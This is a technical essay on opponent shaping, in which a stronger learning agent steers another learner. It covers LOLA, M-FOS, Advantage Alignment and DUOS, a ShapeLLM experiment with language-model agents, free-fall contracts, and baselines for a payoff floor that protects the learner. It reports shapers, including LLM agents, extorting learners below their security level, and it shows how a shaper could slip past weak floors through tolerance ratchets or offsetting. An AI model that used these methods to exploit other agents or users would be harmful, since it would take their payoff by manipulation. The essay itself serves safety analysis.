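# Guaranteeing that a learner is no worse off when a stronger agent shapes it

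## How a stronger agent shapes a learner, and what a payoff floor demands

Opponent shaping is a branch of multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error while interacting with one another. One agent, the shaper, chooses its behaviour to influence the learning of another agent, the learner. The learner moves toward whatever has earned it high payoffs so far and treats the shaper as a fixed part of its surroundings. A shaper that can anticipate those moves can steer the learner into habits that benefit both of them or only the shaper. A payoff floor rules out steering that leaves the learner below the no-influence baseline, which is what the learner would have earned had the shaper not tried to influence its learning.

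Most of the research uses small games that two players repeat many times, most often the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used a version in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, so two agents that each follow their own payoffs usually end up in mutual defection.

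The simplest learner takes small steps uphill on its own expected payoff. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, gave the rule in a form equivalent to this:

$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_L} V_L(\theta_S,\theta_L)$$

Here $\theta_L$ and $\theta_S$ are the parameters of the learner's and the shaper's policies, which set how likely each player is to take each action in each situation. $V_L$ is the learner's expected total payoff, and $\eta$ is the step size. Researchers call an agent that updates this way a naive learner. Its rule treats $\theta_S$ as constant, but the gradient depends on $\theta_S$, so the shaper's policy influences the direction of the learner's update.

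### The shaper's outer problem

A shaper has to plan over a whole sequence of these updates. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, set out a training loop that shows the structure plainly:

1. The procedure draws a learner with fresh starting parameters and clears the shaper's memory.
2. The two agents play one episode, a fixed number of rounds.
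3. The learner updates its parameters from the payoffs of that episode. The shaper's parameters stay as they are, but its memory of the episode carries over.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for $E$ episodes, which together make up a trial.
5. The procedure adds up the shaper's payoffs over the entire trial, changes the shaper's parameters so as to raise that sum, and starts a new trial.

In symbols, the shaper solves

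$$\max_{\theta_S}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{e=1}^{E} J_S(\theta_S,\theta_L^{\,e})\Big],\qquad \theta_L^{\,e+1}=G(\theta_L^{\,e},\tau_e)$$

where $J_S$ is the shaper's payoff in an episode, $\tau_e$ the record of play in episode $e$, and $G$ the learner's update rule. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with an unusual environment. The environment's state includes the learner's parameters, and the learner's update is part of how that state changes. The shaper need not see the parameters, since it can infer a good deal from how the learner plays.

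Memory across episodes matters for this inference. In Khan and colleagues' example of rock-paper-scissors, a shaper that cannot adapt within a trial has to mix its three moves evenly, because the learner would eventually learn to beat any other strategy. A shaper that remembers earlier episodes can change its strategy just as the learner learns to beat it.

Because step 5 scores the sum, a shaper can also benefit from episodes that look like losses. It can cooperate early, while the learner is discovering that cooperation raises its payoff, and defect later, while the learner is slow to stop cooperating. The sum includes only the shaper's payoffs, so any benefit or harm to the learner is a by-product.

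### From LOLA to the methods of 2025 and 2026

The method of Foerster and colleagues, LOLA, looked a single update ahead. A LOLA agent raises $V_S(\theta_S,\theta_L+\Delta\theta_L)$, its payoff after the learner's next step, and differentiates through that step. This adds to the usual gradient a term proportional to

$$\big(\nabla_{\theta_L}V_S\big)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_S}\nabla_{\theta_L}V_L$$

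The left factor shows which changes in the learner would benefit the shaper, and the right factor shows how the shaper's parameters affect the learner's next step. Two LOLA agents playing each other learned tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, and so they cooperated. LOLA requires the shaper to know the learner's payoffs and learning rule, and to know or estimate its parameters.

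Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed the need for the derivatives. Their method, M-FOS, treats the run of episodes as a separate game. The state is the pair of current policies, a move is the shaper's choice of its next policy, and the reward is the payoff of the episode that follows. General-purpose optimisers can then train the shaper over 100 learner updates instead of one. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating enough, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection, so that the learner kept oscillating and never caught up.

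Several newer methods reduce the computation that shaping takes or the knowledge it requires. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned language models with Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that changes one quantity in the standard update. An advantage, $A_t$, is the amount by which an action turned out better than the average for its situation. Ordinary training strengthens the shaper's action at time $t$ in proportion to its own advantage $A^S_t$. Advantage Alignment uses instead

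$$A^S_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^S_k\Big)A^L_t$$

where $\gamma$ discounts with distance in time and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. The bracket sums up how well the shaper has been doing lately. If it has done well, the added term strengthens actions that benefit the learner, and if it has done badly the term weakens them, which amounts to a kind of reciprocity. Training requires the learner's advantages, but the finished policy does not. A finished agent, frozen, guided a naive learner that trained against it toward cooperation.

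*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) sums the same term over all other players and applies it to a simulation of companies and investors under climate risk. Advantage Alignment reached the highest total wealth of the methods compared. But total wealth can rise while a particular company loses, so this result doesn't show whether each participant met a payoff floor.

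A learner can be shaped even when its weights are fixed. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained a sequence model against randomly drawn fixed strategies until it could infer its opponent's strategy and adopt the best reply within a single 100-round episode. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it alone. The new agent learned to extort the model, getting it to cooperate on unfair terms. When two agents that had both learned extortion trained against each other, their play moved toward cooperation.

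*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DUOS, the newest of these methods, which learns the shaper's update rule. After each match, a network reads the shaper's own experience and payoff table and adjusts the shaper's policy. In deployment, it has no access to the learner's parameters, policy or payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players at first cooperated in about half the rounds. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the DUOS shaper in 16.4%. Lee and colleagues then replayed each run with the shaper using its final policy, unchanged, from the first match, and the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The learner's high cooperation therefore depended on how the shaper's policy changed over time, not on the final policy alone.

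### Regret, security level and Stackelberg value

How much a shaper can take depends on how the learner learns. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, analysed this for repeated games of $T$ rounds. Write $a^t$ and $b^t$ for the shaper's and the learner's actions in round $t$, and $u_S$ and $u_L$ for their payoffs. The learner's regret is the extra amount it would have earned from its best single action in hindsight:

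$$R_T=\max_{b}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_L(a^t,b)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_L(a^t,b^t)$$

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret vanishes as the game goes on:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]/T\to 0$$

This definition of regret holds the shaper's moves fixed, which can mislead when the shaper reacts to the learner. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a learner that always cooperates with a tit-for-tat player has a regret of one point per round, even though the tit-for-tat player would have retaliated if the learner had defected.

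A mean-based learner goes by running totals. If $\sigma_{b,t}$ is what action $b$ would have earned up to round $t$, then for some small $\gamma$ that shrinks to zero as $T$ grows,

$$\Pr[b^t=b]\le\gamma\quad\text{whenever}\quad \sigma_{b,t}<\sigma_{b',t}-\gamma T\ \text{ for some other action } b'$$

Several common no-regret algorithms, multiplicative weights among them, are mean-based. A shaper that keeps the same totals can predict nearly every move.

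Two benchmarks come from the game itself. The learner's security level is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the shaper does, using if need be a random mixture $\beta$ of its actions:

$$v_L=\max_{\beta}\min_{a}u_L(a,\beta)$$

The shaper's Stackelberg value is the most it can get by committing openly to a mixture $\alpha$ and letting the learner choose a best response $b^*(\alpha)$, with ties broken in the shaper's favour:

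$$V=\max_{\alpha}u_S\big(\alpha,b^*(\alpha)\big)$$

Deng and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a shaper can get within any chosen margin of $V$ per round against every no-regret learner. The shaper cannot get more than $V$ in the long run if the learner has only two actions or if the game is constant-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. If the learner has three or more actions, the shaper can get more than $V$ against a mean-based learner in some games.

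A no-regret learner also has some protection, because its long-run average payoff cannot fall below its security level $v_L$. Over many rounds, the shaper's moves form a mixture of actions, and against any mixture the learner's best single action earns at least $v_L$. A learner with vanishing regret earns nearly as much on average as that action. This protection is weaker than a payoff floor, because the no-influence baseline may be far above $v_L$.

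### The ShapeLLM experiment

Garcia Segura and colleagues applied the outer loop to language models and called the method ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and both trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. Each move was one token, such as C or D. The learner's prompt contained the rules and the outcome of the last round. The shaper's prompt also contained a count of each joint outcome across all episodes since the trial began.

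Each trial had 5 episodes of 20 rounds, in five parallel games. The learner updated after each episode and the shaper only after the trial. For comparison, the researchers trained two naive learners against each other. After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. The payoffs below are per-round averages from those games, over five training runs (ten for the unshaped pairs in Chicken, the stag hunt and the modified dilemma).

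| Game | Learner without a shaper | Learner with a shaper | Shaper | Learner's security level | Shaper's Stackelberg value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 0.10 | 3.96 | 1 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | 0.03 | −0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 1.01 | 2.98 | 1 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 1 | 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, modified for the shaper | 1.00 | 2.86 | 5.88 | 1 | 1 |

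The last two columns are calculated from the payoff tables for a single round, using the formulas above. In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their coins match and loses a point to the other if they differ. In Chicken, if one player goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. If both swerve, they get 2 each, and if they collide, they lose 5 each. In the stag hunt, the players get 4 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 3.

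In Chicken and the stag hunt, the shaper earned almost exactly its Stackelberg value. Training had in effect committed it to always going straight in Chicken and always hunting stag in the stag hunt. The learner settled on the best reply, which earns it 1 in Chicken and 4 in the stag hunt. The same technique therefore lowered the learner's payoff by about a point in Chicken and tripled it in the stag hunt, because the games have different payoff tables.

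In the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, however, the shaper took far more than its Stackelberg value and the learner fell below its security level. A no-regret learner would not stay below that level for long. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner earned 0.10 per round in the test games, whereas always defecting would have earned it at least 1, so its regret was at least 0.90 per round. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and let it drift down at the end.

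The modified dilemma may be the most instructive case for anyone who wants a payoff floor. The researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the learner's payoffs alone. The learner then ended at 2.86 instead of 0.10. The shaper had the same capacity to steer the learner in both versions, and only its incentive differed. Incentives are hard to tune by hand, though. The researchers also considered paying the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs, but this shifted the game's equilibrium to one in which the shaper cooperates and the learner defects.

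Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested learners with different starting policies. A language model's first inclinations depend on the letters that stand for the actions, so they searched for pairs of letters that made the learner begin with a probability of roughly 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25 of playing the first action (cooperating, heads or swerving). The shaper prevailed in every case:

| Learner's payoff in | Start near 0.75 | Start near 0.50 | Start near 0.25 |
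|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Matching pennies | −0.96 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 |

Learners that started out more cooperative did slightly worse in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. Changes to the prompt had a larger effect. The learner kept 0.53 in the prisoner's dilemma when the payoffs were laid out as a table, and 1.23 in Chicken when the actions were listed in reverse order. In that Chicken test, one of the five runs stayed at mutual swerving. Test games of 50 and 100 rounds gave similar results to games of 20.

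The shaper saw more of the history than the learner did, so a control experiment gave one of two naive learners a count of outcomes within the current episode. This made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken, the better-informed player averaged 2.60 against 1.38, but the advantage reversed, to 1.00 against 3.00, when the letters labelling the other player's actions were changed. The advantage had come from the starting policies, and extra information alone did not amount to shaping.

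These tests are narrower than the word "robustness" suggests. The researchers trained a new shaper for each kind of learner, adjusting the training settings each time, and every learner was the same two-billion-parameter model using the same algorithm. The tests show that the training method works from many starting points, but not whether a single trained shaper could exploit, or help, a learner it had not trained with.

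### The floor, and which results break it

Let $\pi_S$ be the shaper's policy and $\pi_0$ a no-influence policy, a stated rule for how the shaper would have behaved had it not tried to affect the learner's learning. Write $U_L(\pi)$ for the learner's expected average payoff over $T$ rounds when the shaper follows $\pi$. The floor is the condition

$$U_L(\pi_S)\ \ge\ U_L(\pi_0)-\varepsilon,\qquad U_L(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_L(a^t,b^t)\Big]$$

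where $\varepsilon\ge 0$ is a tolerance. The expectation runs over the learner's starting parameters and the random choices of both players. The learner goes on learning on both sides of the inequality, so the two sides compare two different learning histories. The shortfall is $U_L(\pi_0)-U_L(\pi_S)$ whenever that is positive.

Suppose for now that $\pi_0$ replaces the shaper with another naive learner, though other choices are possible, and that the tolerance is zero. Under ShapeLLM, the learner's payoff is then below the floor by 0.90 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1.02 in matching pennies and 0.99 in Chicken. It is above the floor by 2.66 in the stag hunt and 1.86 in the modified dilemma. Results for the earlier shapers are similarly mixed. Payoff scales differ from game to game, so the shortfalls below are not comparable between rows.

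| Shaper and game | Learner's baseline | Learner when shaped | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | −1.98 | −2.14 | 0.16 |
| Lu and colleagues, matching pennies | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Lu and colleagues, Chicken | 0.00 | −1.03 | 1.03 |
| Lu and colleagues, Coin Game | 4.25 | −24.62 | 28.87 |
| Khan and colleagues, Coin Game | 0.26 | −3.35 | 3.61 |
| Khan and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma on a grid | 5.56 | 21.49 | none |
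| Khan and colleagues, matching pennies on a grid | 0.10 | −0.14 | 0.24 |

In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a small grid, and a player loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour. The two grid games keep the familiar payoffs, but cooperating or defecting takes a series of moves. Khan and colleagues used the same method for all three of their rows, and in one of them it nearly quadrupled the learner's payoff.

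The shortfall in the first row is small relative to a baseline that was already poor. Lu and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection, and two naive learners end up close to mutual defection. A floor set at that baseline protects the learner very little. With a tolerance of 0.2, M-FOS would pass even though it earned −0.51 itself. In the same tournament, LOLA earned −1.30 against a naive learner that earned −1.52, which was still 0.46 above the learner's floor. A floor limits how low the learner's payoff can fall, but not how the two parties divide any gain, so a fairly extortionate shaper can satisfy it.

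Two features of the ShapeLLM figures limit what they can show about a payoff floor. First, they come from games played after training had ended, so they leave out what the learners earned or lost during training. The figures of Lu and colleagues instead average over the learner's updates. Second, the Chicken baseline of 2.00 is an average that hardly any learner received. Each unshaped run settled on one player going straight and the other swerving, so a learner got about 3 or about 1. Relative to these payoffs, shaping lowered some learners' payoffs by about two points and left others' unchanged.

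### What an implementer has to decide

None of these experiments imposed a floor during training. Imposing one requires a series of choices, each of which depends on the ones before it.

1. Define the learner's payoff and the span over which it counts. Averaging over the whole course of learning and measuring only the final policy can give opposite verdicts on the same shaper.
2. Choose the no-influence policy $\pi_0$. The comparisons above all put a naive learner in the shaper's seat, and a different rule would move every baseline.
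3. Decide for whom and when the floor must hold: on average over many learners, for each learner separately, or at every stage of learning. The Chicken results would look quite different under each reading.
4. Find a way to estimate the baseline, since no learner lives through both histories. One option is a twin learner, a copy or model of the learner that plays against a partner that does no shaping.
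5. Set the tolerance $\varepsilon$ with the error of that estimate in view. The ShapeLLM baseline in Chicken carried a margin of ±0.58 even with ten runs, so a tolerance of 0.1 would have been impossible to check.
6. Build the floor into the shaper's training. The usual tool for a constraint of this kind is a Lagrange multiplier, here a weight on the learner's payoff that rises while the shaper breaks the floor and falls when there is slack.
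7. Pick the learners for the final test, including some with learning rules and starting policies that the shaper never met in training.

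## Choosing the no-influence baseline

An experimenter can measure what a learner earned under shaping, but what it would have earned without influence depends on what the shaper would have done instead, which the rules of the game do not specify. In Chicken, for example, the learner earned less under ShapeLLM than it would have against another naive learner, so ShapeLLM violated the floor. If the alternative is a shaper that goes straight in every round from the start, the learner learns to swerve and earns 1, slightly less than it got under ShapeLLM, so ShapeLLM meets the floor. Neither alternative adjusts its play to steer the learner as it learns, so both count as "without influence", and the guarantee has no definite meaning until someone specifies the no-influence policy $\pi_0$.

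### Five candidates

The learner's security level $v_L$ is the easiest baseline to work with, because it can be computed from the payoff table without a counterfactual history. Guaranteeing it adds little for a no-regret learner, which reaches that level in the long run anyway. It can also be too strict for a beginner, which may earn less than $v_L$ even against a harmless partner until it finds the right mixture of actions.

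Another possible baseline is how well the learner would do with no shaper at all. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use the value attained when no agent is deployed as the threshold between beneficial and detrimental performance. Their threshold applies to a whole environment, judged by the preferences of the agent's designer, but the same comparison works for a single learner that never met the shaper. In their grid-world example, people gradually move things toward a state they like. The no-agent value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 would come from the present state if it persisted and 3.7 from improvements that people would go on to make. A learner also goes on improving without the shaper, so freezing the baseline at the moment they met would wrongly count that progress as an effect of the shaper. However, a game such as Chicken has no payoffs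 for an absent player, so whoever sets the baseline has to specify what the learner would have done instead, whether that is playing with another partner, working alone or earning nothing.

If the baseline needs another agent in the shaper's place, the usual choice is a naive learner. Garcia Segura and colleagues used this comparison, which isolates the effect of shaping fairly well. But the result depends on learning rates, starting policies and luck, and two naive learners may do badly together. A partner that acts at random is simpler. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) uses the term "natural preference shifts" for the way users' tastes would change under a random recommender, and proposes them as a candidate for safe change. In the prisoner's dilemma, a random partner would set a high baseline, because a learner that always defects against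 a coin-flipping partner averages 2.5 per round, compared with 1 when both players are learners. Marklund and colleagues point out that random actions are almost harmless in some environments and could be very damaging in others, so the baseline doesn't mean the same thing across settings.

The fourth candidate is the fixed strategy or contract that would give the shaper the highest payoff. This baseline still allows some influence, because the shaper chooses the strategy by anticipating the learner's eventual response, but it excludes the extra gain from changing strategy while the learner is still adapting. "Fixed" also needs a definition, because a fixed rule may react to the learner's last move. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best unconditional strategy is to defect, which leaves the learner with a payoff of 1. Tit-for-tat is also a fixed rule, and a learner that comes to cooperate with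 it earns 3.

Finally, one can compare the expected outcome of the shaper's next move with the expected outcome if it withdrew now. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of ways to limit an AI system's effect on the world, calls this the future inaction baseline. It requires a forecast from the present state, but no reconstruction of what would have happened without the shaper's past influence. However, the present state already includes the effects of everything the shaper has done to the learner.

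### The free-fall contract

An example from contract theory shows how far apart these candidates can lie. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, study a principal that hires the same agent again and again and pays by results, because it cannot observe effort. The principal is the shaper here, and the agent is a mean-based learner, which goes by running totals. A success is worth 1 to the principal. In each round the learner picks one of three actions:

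| Action | Cost to the learner | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 |

A contract pays the learner $\alpha$ for each success. An action with success chance $p$ and cost $c$ then gives the learner $\alpha p-c$ on average and the principal $(1-\alpha)p$. The learner is indifferent between actions 1 and 2 at $\alpha=1/3$, and between actions 2 and 3 at $\alpha=2/3$. A principal that offers one contract throughout would overpay at any other rate, so it chooses one of these two and adds a tiny amount to break the tie. The principal earns the same per round at both rates, $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac13$ at $\alpha=1/3$ and $\tfrac13\cdot 1=\tfrac13$ at $\alpha=2/3$, but the learner earns 0 at $\alpha=1/3$ and 1/6 at $\alpha=2/3$.

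The principal can do better by changing the contract halfway through the $T$ rounds:

1. For the first $T/2$ rounds it pays slightly more than 2/3 per success. The learner takes action 3 and earns about 1/6 per round, while the principal earns 1/3. By the end of this phase, actions 2 and 3 both have running totals of about $T/12$, and action 1 has 0.
2. The principal then pays nothing. Each further round takes 1/2 off the total of action 3 and only 1/6 off that of action 2, so the learner drops to action 2.
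3. The total for action 2 stays above zero until the last round, so the learner keeps working. It loses 1/6 per round, while the principal gets a free success every other round on average.

Averaged over all $T$ rounds, the principal and the learner earn

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac{5}{12}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac16-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac16=0$$

Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract, and they proved that when contracts pay a fixed share of the reward, some contract of this shape is the best a principal can do against a mean-based learner. Whether this one breaks the floor depends on the baseline:

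| No-influence policy | Learner's baseline per round | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 | none |
| Security level | 0 | none |
| Principal as an ordinary learner | 0 in the long run | none |
| Fixed contract at 1/3 | 0 | none |
| Fixed contract at 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

In the third row, an ordinary learner is in the principal's position and takes the other side's effort as given. Because it ignores its influence on that effort, it treats payment as a pure cost and cuts it toward zero.

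Guruganesh and colleagues describe the principal's added profit as coming at the agent's expense. That is correct relative to the contract at 2/3, but relative to the contract at 1/3 the learner loses nothing, and the principal's extra 1/12 per round comes from the learner's harder work in the first half. So even "the best static contract" doesn't identify a single baseline, because the two contracts give the principal the same profit but leave the learner with different payoffs.

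An exact tie is unlikely in practice, but near-ties cause a similar problem. In a variant that Guruganesh and colleagues consider, action 3 costs slightly more than 1/2, so the contract at 1/3 is the only best one and the learner's baseline is 0. If action 3 costs slightly less than 1/2, the same arithmetic shows that the only best contract is just under 2/3 and the baseline is just under 1/6. A tiny error in estimating one cost can therefore move the baseline by nearly 1/6, the whole amount in dispute.

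Measuring the learner's regret would not reveal the problem either. The learner earned 0 in total, the same as its best single action in hindsight would have earned, so its regret is 0. This happens because a mean-based learner stays with whichever action is ahead, so its average payoff ends up close to what the best reply to the average contract would have earned. The average contract here pays 1/3.

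A changing contract can also benefit both sides. Guruganesh and colleagues constructed games with $n$ actions in which each step up in effort doubles the expected reward. Costs are set so that a principal using fixed contracts earns almost the same whichever action it induces, while the learner earns more at the higher steps. A slight adjustment then makes a low-effort contract the best fixed one, and most of the possible value is lost. The optimal free-fall contract starts at the top step and ends well before the learner reaches the bottom. Compared with the best fixed contract, it multiplies the principal's payoff by a factor that grows in proportion to $n$ and the learner's by a factor that grows like $\log n$. The effect persists under small changes to the rewards. In such games, banning contract changes to protect the learner would make it worse off.

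The same is true of some defences on the learner's side. A learner with no *swap regret* could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Against such a learner, the principal earns no more by changing the contract over time than by offering the best fixed one. In the games just described, this more careful learner therefore gets the principal's best fixed contract and earns less than the simpler learner.

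There is still a good argument for using a fixed contract as the baseline. To time the free fall, the principal has to know when the relationship will end. Guruganesh and colleagues proved that when the possible end dates range widely enough, no changing contract can guarantee even a small percentage gain over the best fixed one at all of them. A principal that doesn't know the end date can therefore count on roughly what the best fixed contract would earn.

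### What inaction baselines teach

Research on side effects, the unwanted changes that an AI system makes while carrying out a task, has faced a similar choice. A common method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ weights the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines: the agent's starting state, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start, and the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing in place of its last action. The third, called stepwise inaction, is closely related to "withdraw now".

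A starting-state baseline leads to *interference*. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. An agent penalized for any irreversible departure from the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt, because the customer can't un-eat the sushi. A payoff floor fixed at what the learner earned on first contact with the shaper would have a similar flaw. If the learner's prospects were about to worsen for outside reasons, the shaper would be held responsible for the decline and might, for instance, keep the learner away from other partners to prevent it.

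Using inaction as the baseline removes this incentive. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) rewarded an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, and it interfered with the sushi in every episode. When they rewarded it only for tasks that would also have been achievable if it had done nothing, it never interfered. With a neural network estimating the rewards, the same change reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode.

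They also gave a formal test for interference that carries over to a payoff floor. The test is whether following the baseline policy is still optimal when the agent's task reward is removed, leaving only the penalty or bonus. A floor set at $U_L(\pi_0)$ always passes, because a shaper that follows $\pi_0$ meets that floor exactly. A floor set at the starting payoff or the security level may fail, because following $\pi_0$ might not meet it.

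*Offsetting* is the opposite problem, in which the agent undoes its own effect to return to the baseline. Suppose a vase on the belt will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. An inaction baseline treats the intact vase as a deviation from what would have happened, so the agent collects its reward and puts the vase back. A payoff floor carries no penalty for leaving the learner better off, but a shaper that profits from the learner's losses still has a reason to bring the learner back down to the baseline. The free-fall principal, for example, lets the learner build up $T/12$ and then recovers all of it.

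Some offsetting is desirable. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues (2020), an agent has to open a door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under stepwise inaction, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the agent is outside, the open door is the default, so it has no incentive to go back and close it. A baseline that runs from the start compares the outcome with one where the door was never opened, so the agent can avoid the penalty by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommend that baseline for this reason. A shaper can also set up a later harm, for example by training a learner to cooperate without question and then leaving it to partners who will exploit the habit. A floor that runs from first contact would count that loss if it also covered the learner's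 time with those partners.

The approach closest in form to a payoff floor comes from Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*. They gave an agent an extra reward, at the end of its task, based on what others could then expect to earn. In one version the extra term is

$$\sum_{V} P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),V(s_0)\big)$$

where each $V$ is a possible value function of the others, $P(V)$ its probability, $s_0$ the starting state and $s'$ the final one. Losses relative to the start reduce the agent's reward, and gains add nothing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that the best policy might still cause harm and do just enough good to balance it. A floor on total payoff has the same gap. Their baseline is also a snapshot, which suits a setting where the others follow fixed behaviour but not one where the other party is still learning.

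Doing nothing can be harmful. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where inaction probably means a crash. A default this bad would set a payoff floor too low. If a learner depends on the shaper for part of its work, for example, abrupt withdrawal would harm it greatly, and almost any treatment would look good by comparison. Naiff and Goel also warn about baselines set in the distant past, because undoing an old change can do serious harm when others have since made decisions that rely on it. A learner that adapted to the shaper long ago may be better off with compensation than with a return to its old habits.

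### How "withdraw now" becomes a ratchet

A withdraw-now floor has a further weakness when it comes with a tolerance. Let $W_e$ be the total payoff the learner can expect over the whole relationship if the shaper withdraws after episode $e$, including what the learner has already earned. Suppose each episode may lower this figure by at most 0.1:

$$W_{e+1}\ \ge\ W_e-0.1$$

If the learner could expect 10 at the outset, it can expect 9.9 after one episode, and 9.9 is then the standard for the next. After 20 episodes the loss can reach

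$$W_0-W_{20}=\sum_{e=0}^{19}\big(W_e-W_{e+1}\big)\ \le\ 20\times 0.1=2$$

The learner has dropped from 10 to 8, although no single episode broke the rule. If the floor had always been measured from the original 10, with the same tolerance of 0.1, the learner would have fallen below it in the second episode.

Setting the tolerance to zero would stop this in principle, but $W_e$ is an estimate, so some allowance for error is unavoidable. Dividing one overall tolerance among the episodes would give each only 0.005 here, which is probably smaller than the error in the estimate.

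Even a perfect estimate would not help if the test covered only the current episode. A shaper could make the learner more dependent on it in each episode, so that withdrawal became worse for the learner and the baseline kept falling. A similar problem appears in an example from a July 2020 post by Victoria Krakovna, which Flo summarised for the Alignment Newsletter. An agent driving a car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and the car will then keep moving unless the agent brakes. A pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalised for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, the collision is the default, so the agent has no incentive to prevent it.

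The free-fall contract passes a withdraw-now test in much the same way. In the second half the principal pays nothing, which is the same as withdrawing, so the learner is no worse off than if the principal withdrew. But if withdrawal means releasing the learner from the work, the contract fails the test, because a released learner bears no costs while one in free fall loses 1/6 per round. Anyone who uses this baseline has to say which kind of withdrawal they mean.

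Krakovna's post also proposes a compromise for tasks with occasional rewards, in which the inaction baseline restarts from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward. With a payoff floor, the comparison could similarly restart at a few agreed points, such as contract renewals. Each restart disregards any earlier shortfall that the tolerance allowed. The learner's total loss still has a known limit, which is five times the tolerance if there are four restarts.

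### Two objections to the floor

One objection is that a floor forbids ordinary competition. In matching pennies, whatever one player wins the other loses. With a baseline of 0 and no tolerance, the shaper cannot come out ahead on average, a rule that players would not accept in chess or poker. Using the security level as the baseline does not help, because it is also 0.

A different $\pi_0$ helps, up to a point. Suppose a learner has a habit of playing heads 60 per cent of the time. An opponent that responds by always playing heads wins 0.2 per round until the learner adapts. If $\pi_0$ is an opponent that exploits present habits like this without trying to create new ones, the learner's baseline already includes the losses from its existing weaknesses. The floor then excludes only losses beyond those. The two kinds of play are hard to separate, since exploiting a habit also teaches the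 learner something. And in a contest that both sides entered to win, even this may be more protection than anyone wants, so the objection succeeds there. A payoff floor suits relationships in which somebody has a reason to look after the learner, as with a tutor, an employer or a service and its users, but it is a poor general rule for rivals.

The opposite objection is that the floor is too weak, because the shaper may keep the whole surplus. Guruganesh and colleagues recall a known auction result in which a seller facing a mean-based buyer can extract the full value of the trade. The buyer ends up with zero, the same as if it had not taken part, so the seller meets a floor based on the seller's absence.

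This is true, since a floor does not divide gains. Someone who wants them divided can add a share $s$ of the increase in joint payoff:

$$U_L(\pi_S)\ \ge\ U_L(\pi_0)+s\,G$$

where $G$ is the amount by which the two parties' combined payoff under $\pi_S$ exceeds that under $\pi_0$. Relative to the contract at 1/3, the free-fall contract creates a joint gain of 1/12 per round, so an equal split would give the learner 1/24.

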